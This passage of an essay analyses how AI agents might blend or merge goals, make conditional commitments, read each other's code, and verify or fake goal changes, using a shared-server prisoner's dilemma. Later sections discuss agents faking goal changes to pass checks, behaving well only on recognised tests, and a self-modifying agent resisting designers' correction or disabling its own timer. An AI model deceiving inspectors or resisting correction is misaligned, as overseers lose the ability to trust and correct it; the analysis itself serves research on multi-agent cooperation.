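Full replacement removes the need for threats, but whether a partial weight also does so depends on the game. On the server, a weight of 2/3 is enough. In the sharing game, the gift game and quantity competition, the weight must be exactly 1. Just below 1, agents in those three games still need a δ of between 1/3 and 1/2 to enforce the best outcome by threatening to return to single-encounter behaviour. But they get so close to that outcome without any agreement that they lose almost nothing if they can't enforce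 it.

However, a shared goal doesn't protect an agent against a partner that only pretends to have adopted it. An agent that cares about the total would keep cooperating with a selfish defector on the server every round, because cooperating yields a total of 10 and defecting yields only 4. It therefore loses the threat of defection that had given its selfish partner a reason to cooperate.

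## What each agent gains or risks by changing its own goal

A selfish partner can exploit an agent that has adopted a shared goal, so each agent has a reason to let the other change first. Choosing a goal is therefore a game that the agents play before the main one. They are still selfish when they choose, so they judge each goal by the material payoff it would bring them. They count being exploited as a loss, even if they might not mind it once they cared about their partner.

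### A second prisoner's dilemma

Suppose A and B can each stay selfish or put a weight of 2/3 on the other's payoff, and each sees the other's goal before using the server. If both adopt the weight, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium and they can get 6 each. If neither does, they get 2 each. If only A does, B defects and A cooperates anyway, because A's weight is above the 1/4 cut-off against a defector. The material payoffs are therefore (own calculation):

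| | B adopts weight 2/3 | B stays selfish |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts weight 2/3 | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 0, B gets 10 |
| A stays selfish | A gets 10, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

When the agents choose their goals, they face the same prisoner's dilemma as when they chose their actions. Each agent does better by staying selfish whatever the other does, although both would gain if both changed their goals.

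Full replacement doesn't help an agent that changes alone. With a weight of 1, A still cooperates with a selfish B and still gets 0. With a weight below 1/4, A keeps defecting and gets 2, so the change neither helps nor hurts it. Whatever weight B has, A can't do better than to stay selfish (own calculation).

### Goals that a selfish partner can't exploit

In some prisoner's dilemmas, a partial weight is safe but a full one is not. In the earlier example where R is 8 and P is 4, an agent with weight 1/2 can cooperate with a partner like itself but defects against a selfish one. The table shows what A gets with each goal (own calculation).

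| A's goal | B is selfish | B has the same goal as A |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 4 | 4 |
| Weight 1/2 | 4 | 8, or 4 if each expects the other to defect |
| Weight 1 | 0 | 8 |

Here A risks nothing if it alone adopts a weight of 1/2, but it could lose 4 if it replaces its goal entirely. The same is true in any prisoner's dilemma where an agent gains more by defecting against a defector than against a cooperator, as long as the weight lies between the two cut-offs. On the server the cut-offs are in the opposite order, so no weight has this property.

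A different kind of goal would let agents on the server cooperate with each other without being exploited by selfish partners. Alger and Weibull (2018), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, describe agents that place extra value on mutual cooperation itself. On the server, such an agent might value mutual cooperation at 11 instead of 6 and otherwise care only about its own payoff. It would defect against a selfish partner, getting 2 rather than 0. But two such agents could cooperate, because each would value mutual cooperation above the 10 it could get by defecting while the other cooperated.

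If 5% of a large population had this goal and everyone met at random, these agents would average 2.2 while selfish agents got 2 (own calculation). The advantage is small because they rarely meet each other. They also have to recognise each other, and even then two of them might both defect if each expected the other to.

Economists use populations like this to study which goals survive. In these models, agents act on whatever goals they have, and goals spread if they bring their holders higher material payoffs. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) applied this approach to two-player games with a limited number of actions, allowing any preferences over the outcomes. Their result, according to Alger and Weibull, is that if agents can see each other's goals, a way of playing can last only if no other would give a higher payoff when both players adopt it. Mutual defection fails this test in the prisoner's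 dilemma, because newcomers can defect against everyone else and cooperate among themselves.

But agents can also gain from aggression when their goals are visible. Alger and Weibull discuss work by Banerjee and Weibull (1995) on a game of Chicken in which a fighter gets 4 from a partner that yields, two fighters lose 1 each, and two agents that yield get 2 each. A selfish agent yields if it can see that its partner will always fight. The population settles at ten committed fighters for every three selfish agents. The average payoff is about 0.15, compared with 0.67 if everyone were selfish (own calculation). Agents with weights between 1/4 and 2/3 are vulnerable to the same tactic on the server, because they give way to a partner that is sure to defect.

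### When visible concern for a partner pays

On the server, A's concern for a selfish B changes only A's behaviour. In other settings it also changes B's behaviour, and A can profit from B's response. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, asked whether a selfish person would choose to have a conscience. He used the example of blushing, which may expose a lie, but people who are known to blush can benefit greatly in situations that require trust.

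Bester and Güth (1998), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, studied a game in which two agents each choose how much effort to make. In the version that Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, uses, A makes effort x, B makes effort y, and A's payoff is

(m + ky)x − x².

B's payoff has the same form. The number m sets the basic return on effort, and k is how much one agent's effort changes the return on the other's. When one agent works harder, the other has more reason to work if k is positive (the efforts are strategic complements) and less if k is negative (they are strategic substitutes).

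Suppose m is 10 and k is 1/2. If agents A and B are both selfish, each makes an effort of 6.67 and gets a material payoff of 44.4. If A visibly puts a weight of 1/3 on B's payoff, A raises its effort to 7.27. This makes B's effort more productive, so B, still selfish, raises its own to 6.82. A's material payoff rises slightly to 44.6, and B's rises to 46.5. But if A gave B's payoff full weight, A would work so hard that its own material payoff would fall to 42.9. A gains from any weight up to about 0.52 and loses from a higher one (own calculation).

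If both agents can choose their weights, the only stable weight is k/(2 − k), which is 1/3 in this example. The table shows how much of the possible gain the agents capture at that weight (own calculation from Alger's formulas).

| k | Stable weight | Payoff each if selfish | Payoff each at the stable weight | Payoff each with full replacement | Share of gains captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
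| 0.9 | 0.82 | 82.6 | 199.4 | 250 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 44.4 | 46.9 | 50 | 44% |
| −0.5 | −0.20 | 16.0 | 15.6 | 16.7 | −56% |

When k is 1/2, two agents that chose their weights separately would each settle on 1/3. Both would do better still if they raised their weights to 1 together, but neither would gain by doing so alone. *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (2012) finds that a greater shared concern for others can lower the total payoff only if the equilibrium is unstable, meaning roughly that a small disturbance would drive the agents away from it. The equilibria in this example are stable, so raising both weights together would not lower the total payoff (own calculation).

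When k is negative, the stable weight is negative too, so the agents are spiteful and will give up some of their own payoff to lower each other's. Alger gives the example of two people fishing in the same lake, where more fishing by one leaves fewer fish for the other. Two selfish people each fish with an effort of 4 and get a material payoff of 16. If one of them has a weight of −1/2, that person raises their effort to 4.52 and the other cuts back to 3.87. The spiteful person's payoff rises to 16.02, while the other's falls to 14.98. If both were this spiteful, they would get only 14.8 each (own calculation from Alger's example).

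Bester and Güth allowed only weights from 0 to 1 on the other player's payoff, so they found that selfishness was stable when efforts were substitutes. Possajennikov (2000) and Bolle (2000) allowed negative weights and found that spite was stable in that case.

The firms that choose how much to produce are in a similar position. In the earlier example, selfish firms earn 16 each and could earn 18 each if both cut production. If each could visibly choose how much weight to put on the other's profit, both would pick −1/3 and earn only 13.5 each (own calculation). So letting agents choose their own goals doesn't always bring them closer to a merger, and it can leave them worse off than if they had stayed selfish.

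### Why a small change of goal often pays

*What to Maximize If You Must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2002; final version 2007) generalizes these examples. In almost every game where players choose from a continuous range of actions, and for almost every way of distorting a player's goal, some amount of that distortion gives the player a higher material payoff. The result assumes that the players can see each other's goals.

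A small change to an agent's goal affects its payoff by changing both its own action and how others respond. A selfish agent has already chosen the best action for itself, so moving slightly away from that action reduces its payoff very little, but the effect of others' responses need not be small. In the effort game with k at 1/2, a weight of 0.1 leads A to work slightly harder. This lowers A's payoff by about 0.03, while B's extra effort raises it by about 0.15 (own calculation).

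In some games, an agent benefits from a little spite rather than concern for others. Other distortions can also help. In an example from Heifetz and colleagues, agents that overestimate the return on their own effort replace agents that judge it accurately, whether the agents' efforts are complements or substitutes.

The argument also does not carry over directly to games with only a few actions. In the server example, a small weight changes nothing. Heifetz and colleagues note that in such games one has to look at large changes of goal, as Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya did.

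*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, objects that the models assume agents always choose the best action for their current goals, and that concern for others becomes less stable if agents can use richer strategies. In the effort game, for instance, a selfish A that could commit to an effort of 7.14 would earn as much as it could with the best possible weight (own calculation). Concern for others can regain its advantage if complex strategies carry a penalty, because a single goal can guide an agent through many situations. This advantage would be smaller for an AI that could easily store a separate commitment for each situation.

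### When partners can't see each other's goals

If B can't see A's goal, B can't respond when A changes it, so A loses some of its own payoff by acting less selfishly and gets nothing back. In the effort game, a hidden weight of 1/3 lowers A's payoff from 44.4 to 44.1, because B keeps working as if A were selfish. On the server, a hidden weight of 2/3 leaves A with 0 instead of 2 (own calculation).

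Ely and Yilankaya found in *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences* that when goals are hidden and members of a population meet at random, the population's overall behaviour must be an equilibrium of the game with material payoffs. On the server, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection. Agents may still have different goals, as long as those goals lead them to defect.

In *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001) studied whether selfishness survives when goals are hidden and members of a society interact in many small groups. In nearly all standard settings, a selfish population returns to selfishness after a small number of agents with other goals appear. In many settings, selfishness wins whatever mix of goals the population starts with.

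Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya reached a similar conclusion for games with a limited number of actions. According to Alger and Weibull, they found that when goals are hidden, every stable population plays an equilibrium of the material game. They also found that an equilibrium can last if any player would lose by being the only one to change its action. Mutual defection on the server meets this condition.

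These results assume a very large population in which agents meet at random. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, consider what happens when agents are more likely to meet others like themselves. The stable preferences are then those of the moralists described earlier, even when goals are hidden.

On the server, a few cooperators among defectors do better than the defectors if more than a third of their partners are also cooperators. Once nearly everyone cooperates, a few defectors do worse than the cooperators only if more than half of their partners are also defectors (own calculation). Hidden concern for others could therefore survive among AI agents if copies of the same model dealt mainly with one another.

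Partners may also see each other's goals only occasionally or imperfectly. Heifetz and colleagues revisit their example of agents that overestimate the return on their own effort, this time letting agents see each other's goals in only some encounters. The distortion is then smaller, but it disappears only if goals are always hidden. If agents see each other's goals half the time, the stable distortion is about half as large as with full visibility (own calculation from their formula).

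How much a signal reveals about a partner's goal matters as well as how often it arrives. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that even a rare signal can upset an otherwise stable equilibrium if it fully reveals that goal. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, showed that an almost uninformative signal can't, however often agents receive it. For two AIs on the server, an occasional reliable inspection could therefore do more to undermine mutual defection than constant vague reassurance.

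An agent would do best if it could display a generous goal while keeping a selfish one. If faking carries no penalty, others have no reason to believe the display, and the advantage of a visible goal disappears. Heifetz and colleagues also examine a penalty that grows with the gap between the displayed goal and the real one. Real distortions of an agent's goal then survive, but agents exaggerate them. When the penalty is small enough, agents display twice the distortion they have (own calculation from their formula). By the same logic, an AI that benefits from looking cooperative might really care about its partner, but less than it appears to.

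### The selfish case for keeping a larger weight on oneself

Even if each agent could see that the other had changed its goal, one might lose by merging. Suppose A holds 10 units of computing time, each worth 1 to A and 1.2 to B. Under a merged goal with equal weights, B gets all 10 units because it values them more. The total rises from 10 to 12, but A's own payoff falls from 10 to 0. If A instead puts a weight of 0.7 on B's payoff, a unit is worth 0.84 to A if B gets it and 1 if A keeps it, so A keeps all 10 (own calculation).

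Oesterheld's argument for equal weights, by contrast, concerns agents in similar positions that each have chances to help the other. If B also held units worth 1 each to B and 1.2 to A, the agents would swap holdings after an equal-weight merger. Both would gain if B held between 8.4 and 11.9 units. A would lose by merging if B held fewer, and B would lose if it held more (own calculation).

In the first example, the partial weight protects A only by giving up the whole gain of 2. The protection is also unreliable, because if each unit were worth 2 to B, A would value it at 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 in B's hands and would give everything away. An indexical term makes A require a larger benefit to B before it makes a sacrifice, but it doesn't limit A's losses.

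### What it costs to make a merger acceptable

A selfish agent will agree to a merger only if it expects to get at least as much as it would without one. The agents could try to meet this condition by giving A's payoff more weight in the shared goal, by having B pay A, or by guaranteeing A a minimum payoff.

Unequal weights give the agents little control over how the units are divided in this example. If the weights on A's and B's payoffs add up to 1, all 10 units go to B when A's weight is below 6/11, or about 0.55, and all of them stay with A when its weight is higher. At exactly 6/11, every division scores the same under the merged goal, so the agents need another rule to choose one, such as a coin toss. If each extra unit were worth less to an agent the more it already had, a small change in the weights would move only a few units.

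If both agents value money equally, B can pay A for the units and preserve the whole gain. For example, if B pays 11, A ends up with 11 and B with 1, so each is better off by 1. The pair keeps less of the gain if B can only offer something that A values less than B does. If A gets only 0.9 of value for each unit of value that B gives up, B must give up at least 11.1 to make up for A's loss, and the pair captures at most 44% of the gain. If A gets less than 0.83 per unit, no transfer leaves both agents better off (own calculation).

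If A is guaranteed a minimum payoff of 10, it keeps all its units and the pair gains nothing. A lower minimum lets the pair capture part of the gain but leaves A worse off, so a selfish A would refuse it. With a minimum of 6, for example, A gives up 4 units and the pair captures 40% of the gain.

Guarantees require smaller sacrifices when they cover several dealings at once. Suppose B also holds 5 units, each worth 1 to B and 1.2 to A. If both stay selfish, A gets 10 and B gets 5. The table compares the possible arrangements (own calculation).

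| Arrangement | A gets | B gets | Share of gains captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each puts weight 0.7 on the other | 10 | 5 | 0% |
| Merger with equal weights | 6 | 12 | 100% |
| Merger with weight 0.6 on A's payoff and 0.4 on B's | 16 | 0 | 33% |
| Merger with equal weights and at least 10 for A | 10 | 7.2 | 73% |
| Merger with equal weights, and B pays A 5.5 | 11.5 | 6.5 | 100% |

A would refuse a merger with equal weights and no other terms. B would refuse one that put a weight of 0.6 on A's payoff. The guarantee makes the merger acceptable to both, because A receives B's 5 units and needs to keep only 4 of its own to reach 10. The pair still loses about a quarter of the gains, since A keeps 4 units that B could use better. The payment preserves all the gains, as long as B has money that A values as much as B does.

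A guarantee also requires the agents to agree on what each would have received without the merger. In the example this is clear, because each agent would have kept its own units. On the server, it could be 2 each if the agents expected mutual defection, or 6 each if they were patient enough to cooperate while selfish. The merger gives each agent 6, so it already meets a guarantee of 2. If the baseline is 6, neither agent gains from the merger, so neither has a selfish reason to accept a risk for it.

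The timing of payments matters too. Once both agents care only about the total, B has no reason to pay A what it promised, because the payment wouldn't change the total. A might therefore insist on payment before it changes its goal. But a selfish A could then take the money and keep its old goal, unless B could check that A had changed.

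## Changes of goal that depend on the partner or can be undone

Each agent on the shared server has a reason not to change its goal first, because if its partner stays selfish, the partner gets 10 and it gets 0. An agent can avoid this risk with a conditional offer: "I adopt a weight of 2/3 on your payoff if you verifiably adopt one on mine." If the partner doesn't match the offer, neither goal changes and both get 2.

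### Adopting a weight only if the partner does

The conditional offer adds a third option to the game in which the agents choose their goals. The table gives A's material payoff first, then B's (own calculation).

| | B adopts on condition | B adopts regardless | B stays selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| A adopts on condition | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 2, 2 |
| A adopts regardless | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| A stays selfish | 2, 2 | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

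If both agents make the conditional offer, both adopt the weight and get 6. An agent that withdrew its offer would get 2, so this is an equilibrium. The offer is also safe, because an agent that makes it to a selfish partner gets 2, the same as if it had stayed selfish. It is still an equilibrium for both agents to stay selfish, but either one loses nothing by making the offer instead. The payoffs in the table would be the same if the agents offered full replacement, so the condition makes both kinds of change equally safe.

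Conditional offers can be circular, though. If each agent will adopt the weight only if the other does, their offers are consistent with both adopting it and with neither adopting it. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues) gives an example with no consistent outcome. Two shops each advertise a television for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, so each price would have to be $50 below the other.

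Their solution is to make each commitment depend on the other side's commitment rather than on the resulting action. In their example, a divorcing couple can each hire a tough lawyer, hire a flexible one or act alone. Tough lawyers always fight. Flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and fight everyone else. The lawyers know each other's type, so every pairing has one definite outcome. With the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, hiring a flexible lawyer is at least as good as any alternative, whatever the other spouse does. An AI could likewise offer to change its goal only if its partner makes the same kind of offer.

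### Concern that rises with the partner's concern

A condition can also be gradual. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, suggested that people care more about others who are themselves kind. In the model, each player has a fixed coefficient a between −1 and 1, which is positive for altruists and negative for spiteful players. Player i gives player j's payoff a weight of

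(aᵢ + λaⱼ) / (1 + λ),

where λ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the other player's character matters. The formula isn't circular, because it uses the partner's fixed coefficient and not the weight that the partner ends up with.

Levine tested the model on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, leaving both with nothing. With λ at zero, the model couldn't explain the results. Responders rejected so many offers that a lot of them had to be spiteful, but proposers from the same population demanded less than spiteful people would. The data make more sense if a greedy demand reveals a spiteful proposer, whom even fairly mild responders are willing to hurt. Levine settled on a λ of 0.45, with coefficients of 0.29 for 28% of people, −0.22 for 52% and −0.9 for the other 20%.

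These estimates imply that 72% of people would pay something to make an average stranger poorer (own calculation), which is hard to believe. What the formula measures as spite may be anger at an unfair offer. The evidence that people respond to each other's apparent kindness is stronger than the evidence for these estimates.

On the shared server, Levine's formula doesn't protect an agent well enough from a selfish partner. Two agents with a coefficient of 0.7 give each other a weight of 0.7 and cooperate. If one of them meets a selfish partner, with a coefficient of 0, its weight drops to 0.48 when λ is 0.45 and to 0.35 when λ is 1. An agent defects against a defector only if its weight is below 1/4, so the partner can still exploit it. It would need a λ above 1.8 to defend itself, which the model doesn't allow (own calculation). It would defect against a spiteful partner with a coefficient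 of −0.9, because its weight would be 0.20 when λ is 0.45. The all-or-nothing offer protects the agent better because the weight drops straight to zero.

### Programs that read each other

A software agent can make its choices depend on its partner's code. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies a game in which each player submits a program that chooses its action, and each program can read the other's text. One program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. If both agents on the server submit this program, each gets 6, and an agent that switched to any other program would get at most 2. The agents could use the same program for a change of goal by replacing "cooperate" with "adopt the weight".

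Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any payoffs the players could reach by choosing their actions independently, as long as each gets at least what it could secure alone. Some of these deals are lopsided. In episode 49 of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI safety research, Caspar Oesterheld describes a player that cooperates 60% of the time and requires its partner to cooperate always. On the server, the demanding agent would get 7.6 and its partner 3.6, still more than 2 (own calculation). Readable code can stop agents from cheating each other, but they still have to bargain over who gets what.

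Matching the text exactly is also fragile. If one programmer adds a space, the two programs no longer match and both defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz et al., 2014) studies programs that avoid this by reasoning about what the partner will do. One of them cooperates if it can prove that its partner will cooperate, and otherwise defects.

When this program meets a copy of itself, each seems to need the other's proof before it can finish its own. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, removes this difficulty. It states that if a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", the system can prove the statement itself. The statement "both programs cooperate" meets this condition, because if it is provable, both programs will find the proof and cooperate, which makes it true. A proof therefore exists, and both programs find it and cooperate. Later work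 showed that this still happens when the programs search only for proofs up to a certain length, provided the limit is high enough.

Small differences between such programs can change whether they cooperate. One program cooperates unless it can prove that its partner will defect. Two copies of it defect against each other, because the same self-fulfilling logic now leads to defection, even though the program may sound more trusting. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved that when this program meets the one that cooperates only after finding a proof, the trusting program cooperates and the other defects. On the server, the trusting program would get 0.

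Proofs about the partner may be impossible to find if it is a large neural network, so running it may be more practical. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates how the partner would play against it and copies that move. Without ε, two such programs would simulate each other forever. If ε is 0.05, they run 19 nested simulations on average before one cooperates outright and the others copy it.

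On the server, this program sustains cooperation for any ε up to 1/3. A selfish partner that defects slightly more often gains 4 from each defection but loses 6 whenever the program copies it, which happens with probability 1 − ε. The partner therefore has the same incentive to cooperate as an agent that puts weight 1 − ε on its partner's payoff, and this weight must again be at least 2/3 (own calculation). A partner that reliably copies an agent can thus make it unnecessary to change that agent's goal.

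Oesterheld argues in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) that the simulating program and the proof-based ones can cooperate with each other, so agents don't all have to use the same method. Simulation is harder in groups because, if each program simulates two partners and each of those simulates two more, the process may never end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by having each program use random numbers to decide how many levels to simulate, and then give the programs it simulates fewer levels. If all the programs share random numbers, they can sustain nearly every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can. Without shared random numbers, they can't sustain some of those outcomes.

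Language models can now take part in such games. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) reports that models wrote programs that analysed a partner's code and adapted to it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' strategies, in place of formal proofs.

If selfish agents can cooperate by reading each other's programs, they may not need to change their goals. Changing goals is still useful in situations nobody foresaw. An agent that cares about its partner has a reason to share a new kind of chip, even though its program's cooperation on the server doesn't show whether it would. But the partner would have to check much more to verify the agent's goal than its behaviour on the server.

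### How often a fake has to fail

Suppose B honestly adopts the weight on condition that A does, and A only pretends to. Let q be the probability that A's fake passes B's check. If it passes, B cooperates and A gets 10. If it fails, B stays selfish and both get 2. A would get 6 by changing honestly, so faking pays when 10q + 2(1 − q) is more than 6, or

q > (R − P) / (T − P) = 1/2.

The threshold is the same for a weight of 2/3 and for full replacement, because a deceived partner cooperates in both cases. On the server, the partner keeps cooperating even after discovering the deception, since both weights are above 1/4. Partial blending has an advantage only in games like the earlier one with R at 8 and P at 4, where an agent with weight 1/2 defects against a selfish partner.

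Checks can also reject honest changes. If an honest change passes with probability h, a partner gains more by faking when q, the probability that a fake passes, is above h/2. A check that wrongly rejects a fifth of honest partners must catch at least 60% of fakes to deter faking. The agents could make faking riskier by requiring a deposit that a partner loses if it fails the check. With a deposit of 8 and a check that never rejects honest partners, faking would be the better choice only if q were above 3/4 (own calculation).

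A conditional offer can be worth making even if many partners are fakers. If a fake passes half the time, the offer brings an average of 6 − 5f, where f is the fraction of partners that fake. Staying selfish brings 2, so the offer is better as long as fewer than 80% of partners are fakers (own calculation). An agent loses only 2 when a fake fools it, compared with the 4 it gains from an honest deal. It would need to be more careful if the possible loss were larger.

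A commenter on *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* predicted that agents that could sometimes fake their source code would easily tip back into defection. The calculation supports this only for fakes that pass more than half the time. But the commenter also pointed out that programmers often miss bugs, some of which let attackers turn a small flaw into a large change in behaviour. A faker could plant such a bug deliberately.

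### Whether AIs could check each other's goals

Checks are useless if an agent can always change what it does without changing what its partner sees. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the only stable outcomes in that case are those of the original game, which on the server means mutual defection. However much A reveals about itself, what it reveals has to differ depending on whether it will cooperate.

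Partial information can be enough for cooperation, however. Duclaux and colleagues gave eight simple programs imperfect clues about which of the others they were facing. A program cooperated if it was confident enough that its partner was one it would choose to cooperate with. When programs required 80% confidence, clues about behaviour that removed 47% of their uncertainty led only to mutual defection. At 48%, full cooperation became possible, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required only 50% confidence needed clues that removed 14% of the uncertainty, while those that required certainty needed complete information. The exact figures depend on these eight programs, and outside the experiment a faker could write a new program that looks like one of the cooperative ones.

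Those who expect AIs to verify each other point out that software is easier to inspect than a person. An agent could run a copy of its partner in thousands of situations before agreeing to anything. Organisations could also publish the programs that make their decisions, as in Oesterheld's example of a charity that publishes its code for allocating donations. AIs that would gain a lot from cooperating would have good reason to improve methods of inspection. If an agent must first reveal private information, it could do so conditionally, as *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* proposes.

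Sceptics doubt that a neural network's goal can be read from its weights, and compare this to reading a person's goal from a brain scan. Tests of behaviour are also unreliable because, as Duclaux and colleagues note, an agent that can tell tests from real situations can behave well on every test and defect elsewhere. An AI could also show its partner one copy of itself while other copies kept the old goal. An AI clever enough to prove that its goal had changed might also be able to fake the proof.

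The sceptics have the stronger case about goals. A check on the server needs to catch only half the fakes, and testing might achieve that if the agents can't recognise the tests. But a shared goal is most valuable in situations that nobody tested, where a faker would be least likely to be caught. So AIs will probably be able to check specific commitments well before they can check goals.

### Whether an agent would take its old goal back

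Even a successful check shows an agent's goal only at the time of the check. The agent might later return to its old goal, but it would use its current goal to decide whether to do so. Suppose B is cooperating and A could revoke its change in order to defect. Under A's blended goal, this choice is the same as whether to defect without revoking, so A refuses to revoke exactly when its weight is at least the 2/3 needed for cooperation (own calculation).

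The right to revoke thus adds no temptation to defect in a single encounter with an unsuspecting partner. An agent with a lower weight would defect against a cooperator anyway, without changing its goal first.

The argument assumes that A evaluates changes to itself sensibly. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, show how this can go wrong by comparing three kinds of agent:

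- A realistic agent judges the future by its current goal and understands that a new goal would change its later actions. Everitt and colleagues prove that it makes only changes that do no harm by its original goal.
- A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the goal it will have then. It does best to adopt a goal that gives every outcome the highest possible score. In one example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it do this, and no longer needs to win.
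- An ignorant agent uses its current goal but doesn't realise that changing the goal would change its actions. It is indifferent to such changes and may make one by accident.

A partner can rely only on a realistic agent to keep a blended goal. The partner therefore needs to check both how much weight the agent gives it and how the agent evaluates changes to itself.

On the server, a selfish A can serve its old goal by replacing it with a blended one, because B adopts the weight only if A does. The result from Everitt and colleagues seems to imply that a realistic selfish agent would never make this change, but they assume that the rest of the world doesn't react to an agent's changes to itself.

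This exception can also work against the deal later. Suppose A and B each have weight 1/2 and have settled into a pattern in which A cooperates and B defects, which A values at 5. If A visibly became selfish again, B would see that A was sure to defect and would cooperate. A values that outcome at 10, so it would revoke its change of goal. If B's change lapsed whenever A's did, both would defect, which A values at only 3, so A would keep its new goal. At weights of 2/3 or more, A would have no reason to disrupt mutual cooperation even if B's change didn't lapse (own calculation).

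### Who can undo the change

A selfish agent might want a right to revoke its change of goal to protect itself from a partner that cheats. On the server, it would usually not use that right. Suppose A gives B's payoff a weight of 0.7 and discovers that B only pretended to change. A values being exploited at 7. By its current values, becoming selfish again would be worth 3.4 if both then defected. A therefore prefers to stay exploited, unless it expects that threats from a selfish A would bring B back to cooperation.

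Requiring joint consent is no better protection, because a selfish B would never agree to release A. It mainly stops either agent from withdrawing as a bargaining tactic. It also doesn't help agents that have fully merged on bad terms, because both now judge the terms by the merged goal and so approve of them. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar problem for designers who give an agent the wrong goal, since a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it.

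An automatic rule doesn't depend on what the agents want after the change. The table compares four arrangements on the server when A has weight 0.7 (own calculation).

| How the change ends | If B also changed honestly | If B only pretended |
|---|---|---|
| A can revoke alone | A keeps its new goal | B exploits A, and A still keeps its new goal |
| Both must agree | Both keep their new goals | B exploits A and refuses to release it |
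| A's change lapses if B defects | Both keep their new goals | B exploits A once, then both defect |
| A timer ends both changes | Both cooperate until the end | B exploits A until the end |

The automatic lapse protects A's original goal best, but A must not be able to switch it off. Once B has defected, A would want to cancel the lapse, because it prefers 7 to 3.4. A lapse can also go wrong if A mistakes an accident for defection, a risk that a timer avoids.

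### When both agents know the end date

With a timer, the agents know exactly when their shared interests will end, which is a serious problem for cooperation that depends on threats. Suppose two selfish agents know that they will use the server ten more times. In the tenth round, neither has any future cooperation to lose, so both defect. They have none to lose in the ninth round either, since both will defect in the tenth whatever happens. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they always defect and get 2 each time.

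Agents with a weight just above 2/3 don't have this problem. Cooperating is the better choice for them in each round whatever comes later, so they cooperate until the timer runs out and then go back to defecting.

Agents with weights between 1/4 and 2/3 can also cooperate for most of the period. At a weight of 1/2, for example, they could agree to cooperate for nine rounds and both choose at random in the tenth, with equilibrium probabilities. An agent that cheats earlier must give way to the other in every remaining round. If it cheats in the ninth round, it gains 1 by its blended goal and then loses 2.7 in the tenth. The table shows the results of such plans over ten rounds if the agents count every round equally (own calculation).

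| Weight on the partner | Rounds of sure cooperation | Payoff for each agent | Share of gains captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | 0 | 20 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 7 | 50.6 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 59.1 | 98% |
| Above 2/3 | 10 | 60 | 100% |

The threats work here because the last round has more than one equilibrium, so the agents can choose between them based on what happened in earlier rounds. Below 1/4, the last round always ends in mutual defection, so the agents can't make such threats.

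A known end also does less damage if agents are unsure how selfish their partners are. Levine examined an experiment in which two players took turns either taking 80% of a pot of money or passing, which doubled the pot, for at most four moves. If both players were selfish, the first would take the money at once, but only 8% did. Of the players who reached the last move, 18% passed, giving up $1.60 so that the other player got $5.60 more. This was common enough that a selfish player would earn more on the third move by passing (about $1.81 on average) than by taking ($1.60). Passing on that move earns more on average if more than one partner in seven would pass on the last move (own calculation).

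Agents can also avoid a known end by stopping the timer at a random time. If each round has a 10% chance of being the last, agents always have future cooperation to lose. Cooper and colleagues' simulating programs rely on a similar uncertainty, because a program can't determine whether it is making the final choice or running inside another program's simulation.

Short, renewable terms could limit the damage from fakes. Suppose a fake always passes the first check, but the partner discovers it by the end of the first term and refuses to renew. The faker gets 10 per round during that term and 2 afterwards, while an honest agent gets 6 throughout. An agent that fakes from the start then gets more in total than an honest one only if the first term covers more than half of the relationship.

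However, an agent could change its goal honestly for several terms and fake the change only in the last one. If both agents know which term is last, each expects the other to fake it, so neither will agree to that term. The term before it then becomes the last, and the same reasoning rules out every earlier term. If the number of terms is uncertain, agents that care equally about all terms can keep renewing honestly when the chance of another term is at least 1/2 (own calculation).

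### Preparing for the end

An agent with a blended goal has reason to oppose the timer that would end the blend. At weight 0.7, A values a round of mutual cooperation at 10.2 and a round of mutual defection at 3.4, so it would agree with B to extend both changes. It would even extend its own change alone, because it values being exploited by a selfish B at 7 (own calculation). A realistic agent would therefore try to disable its timer for the same reason that it would resist any other change to its goal.

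If A can't stop the timer, it might try to bind its selfish successor. It could submit a program that commits it to cooperate later, or give B in advance the resources it had planned to spend on B after the end date. B would welcome this, but the original selfish A would not. Before adopting the weight, a selfish A should therefore make itself unable to change the timer and limit how much it can give away.

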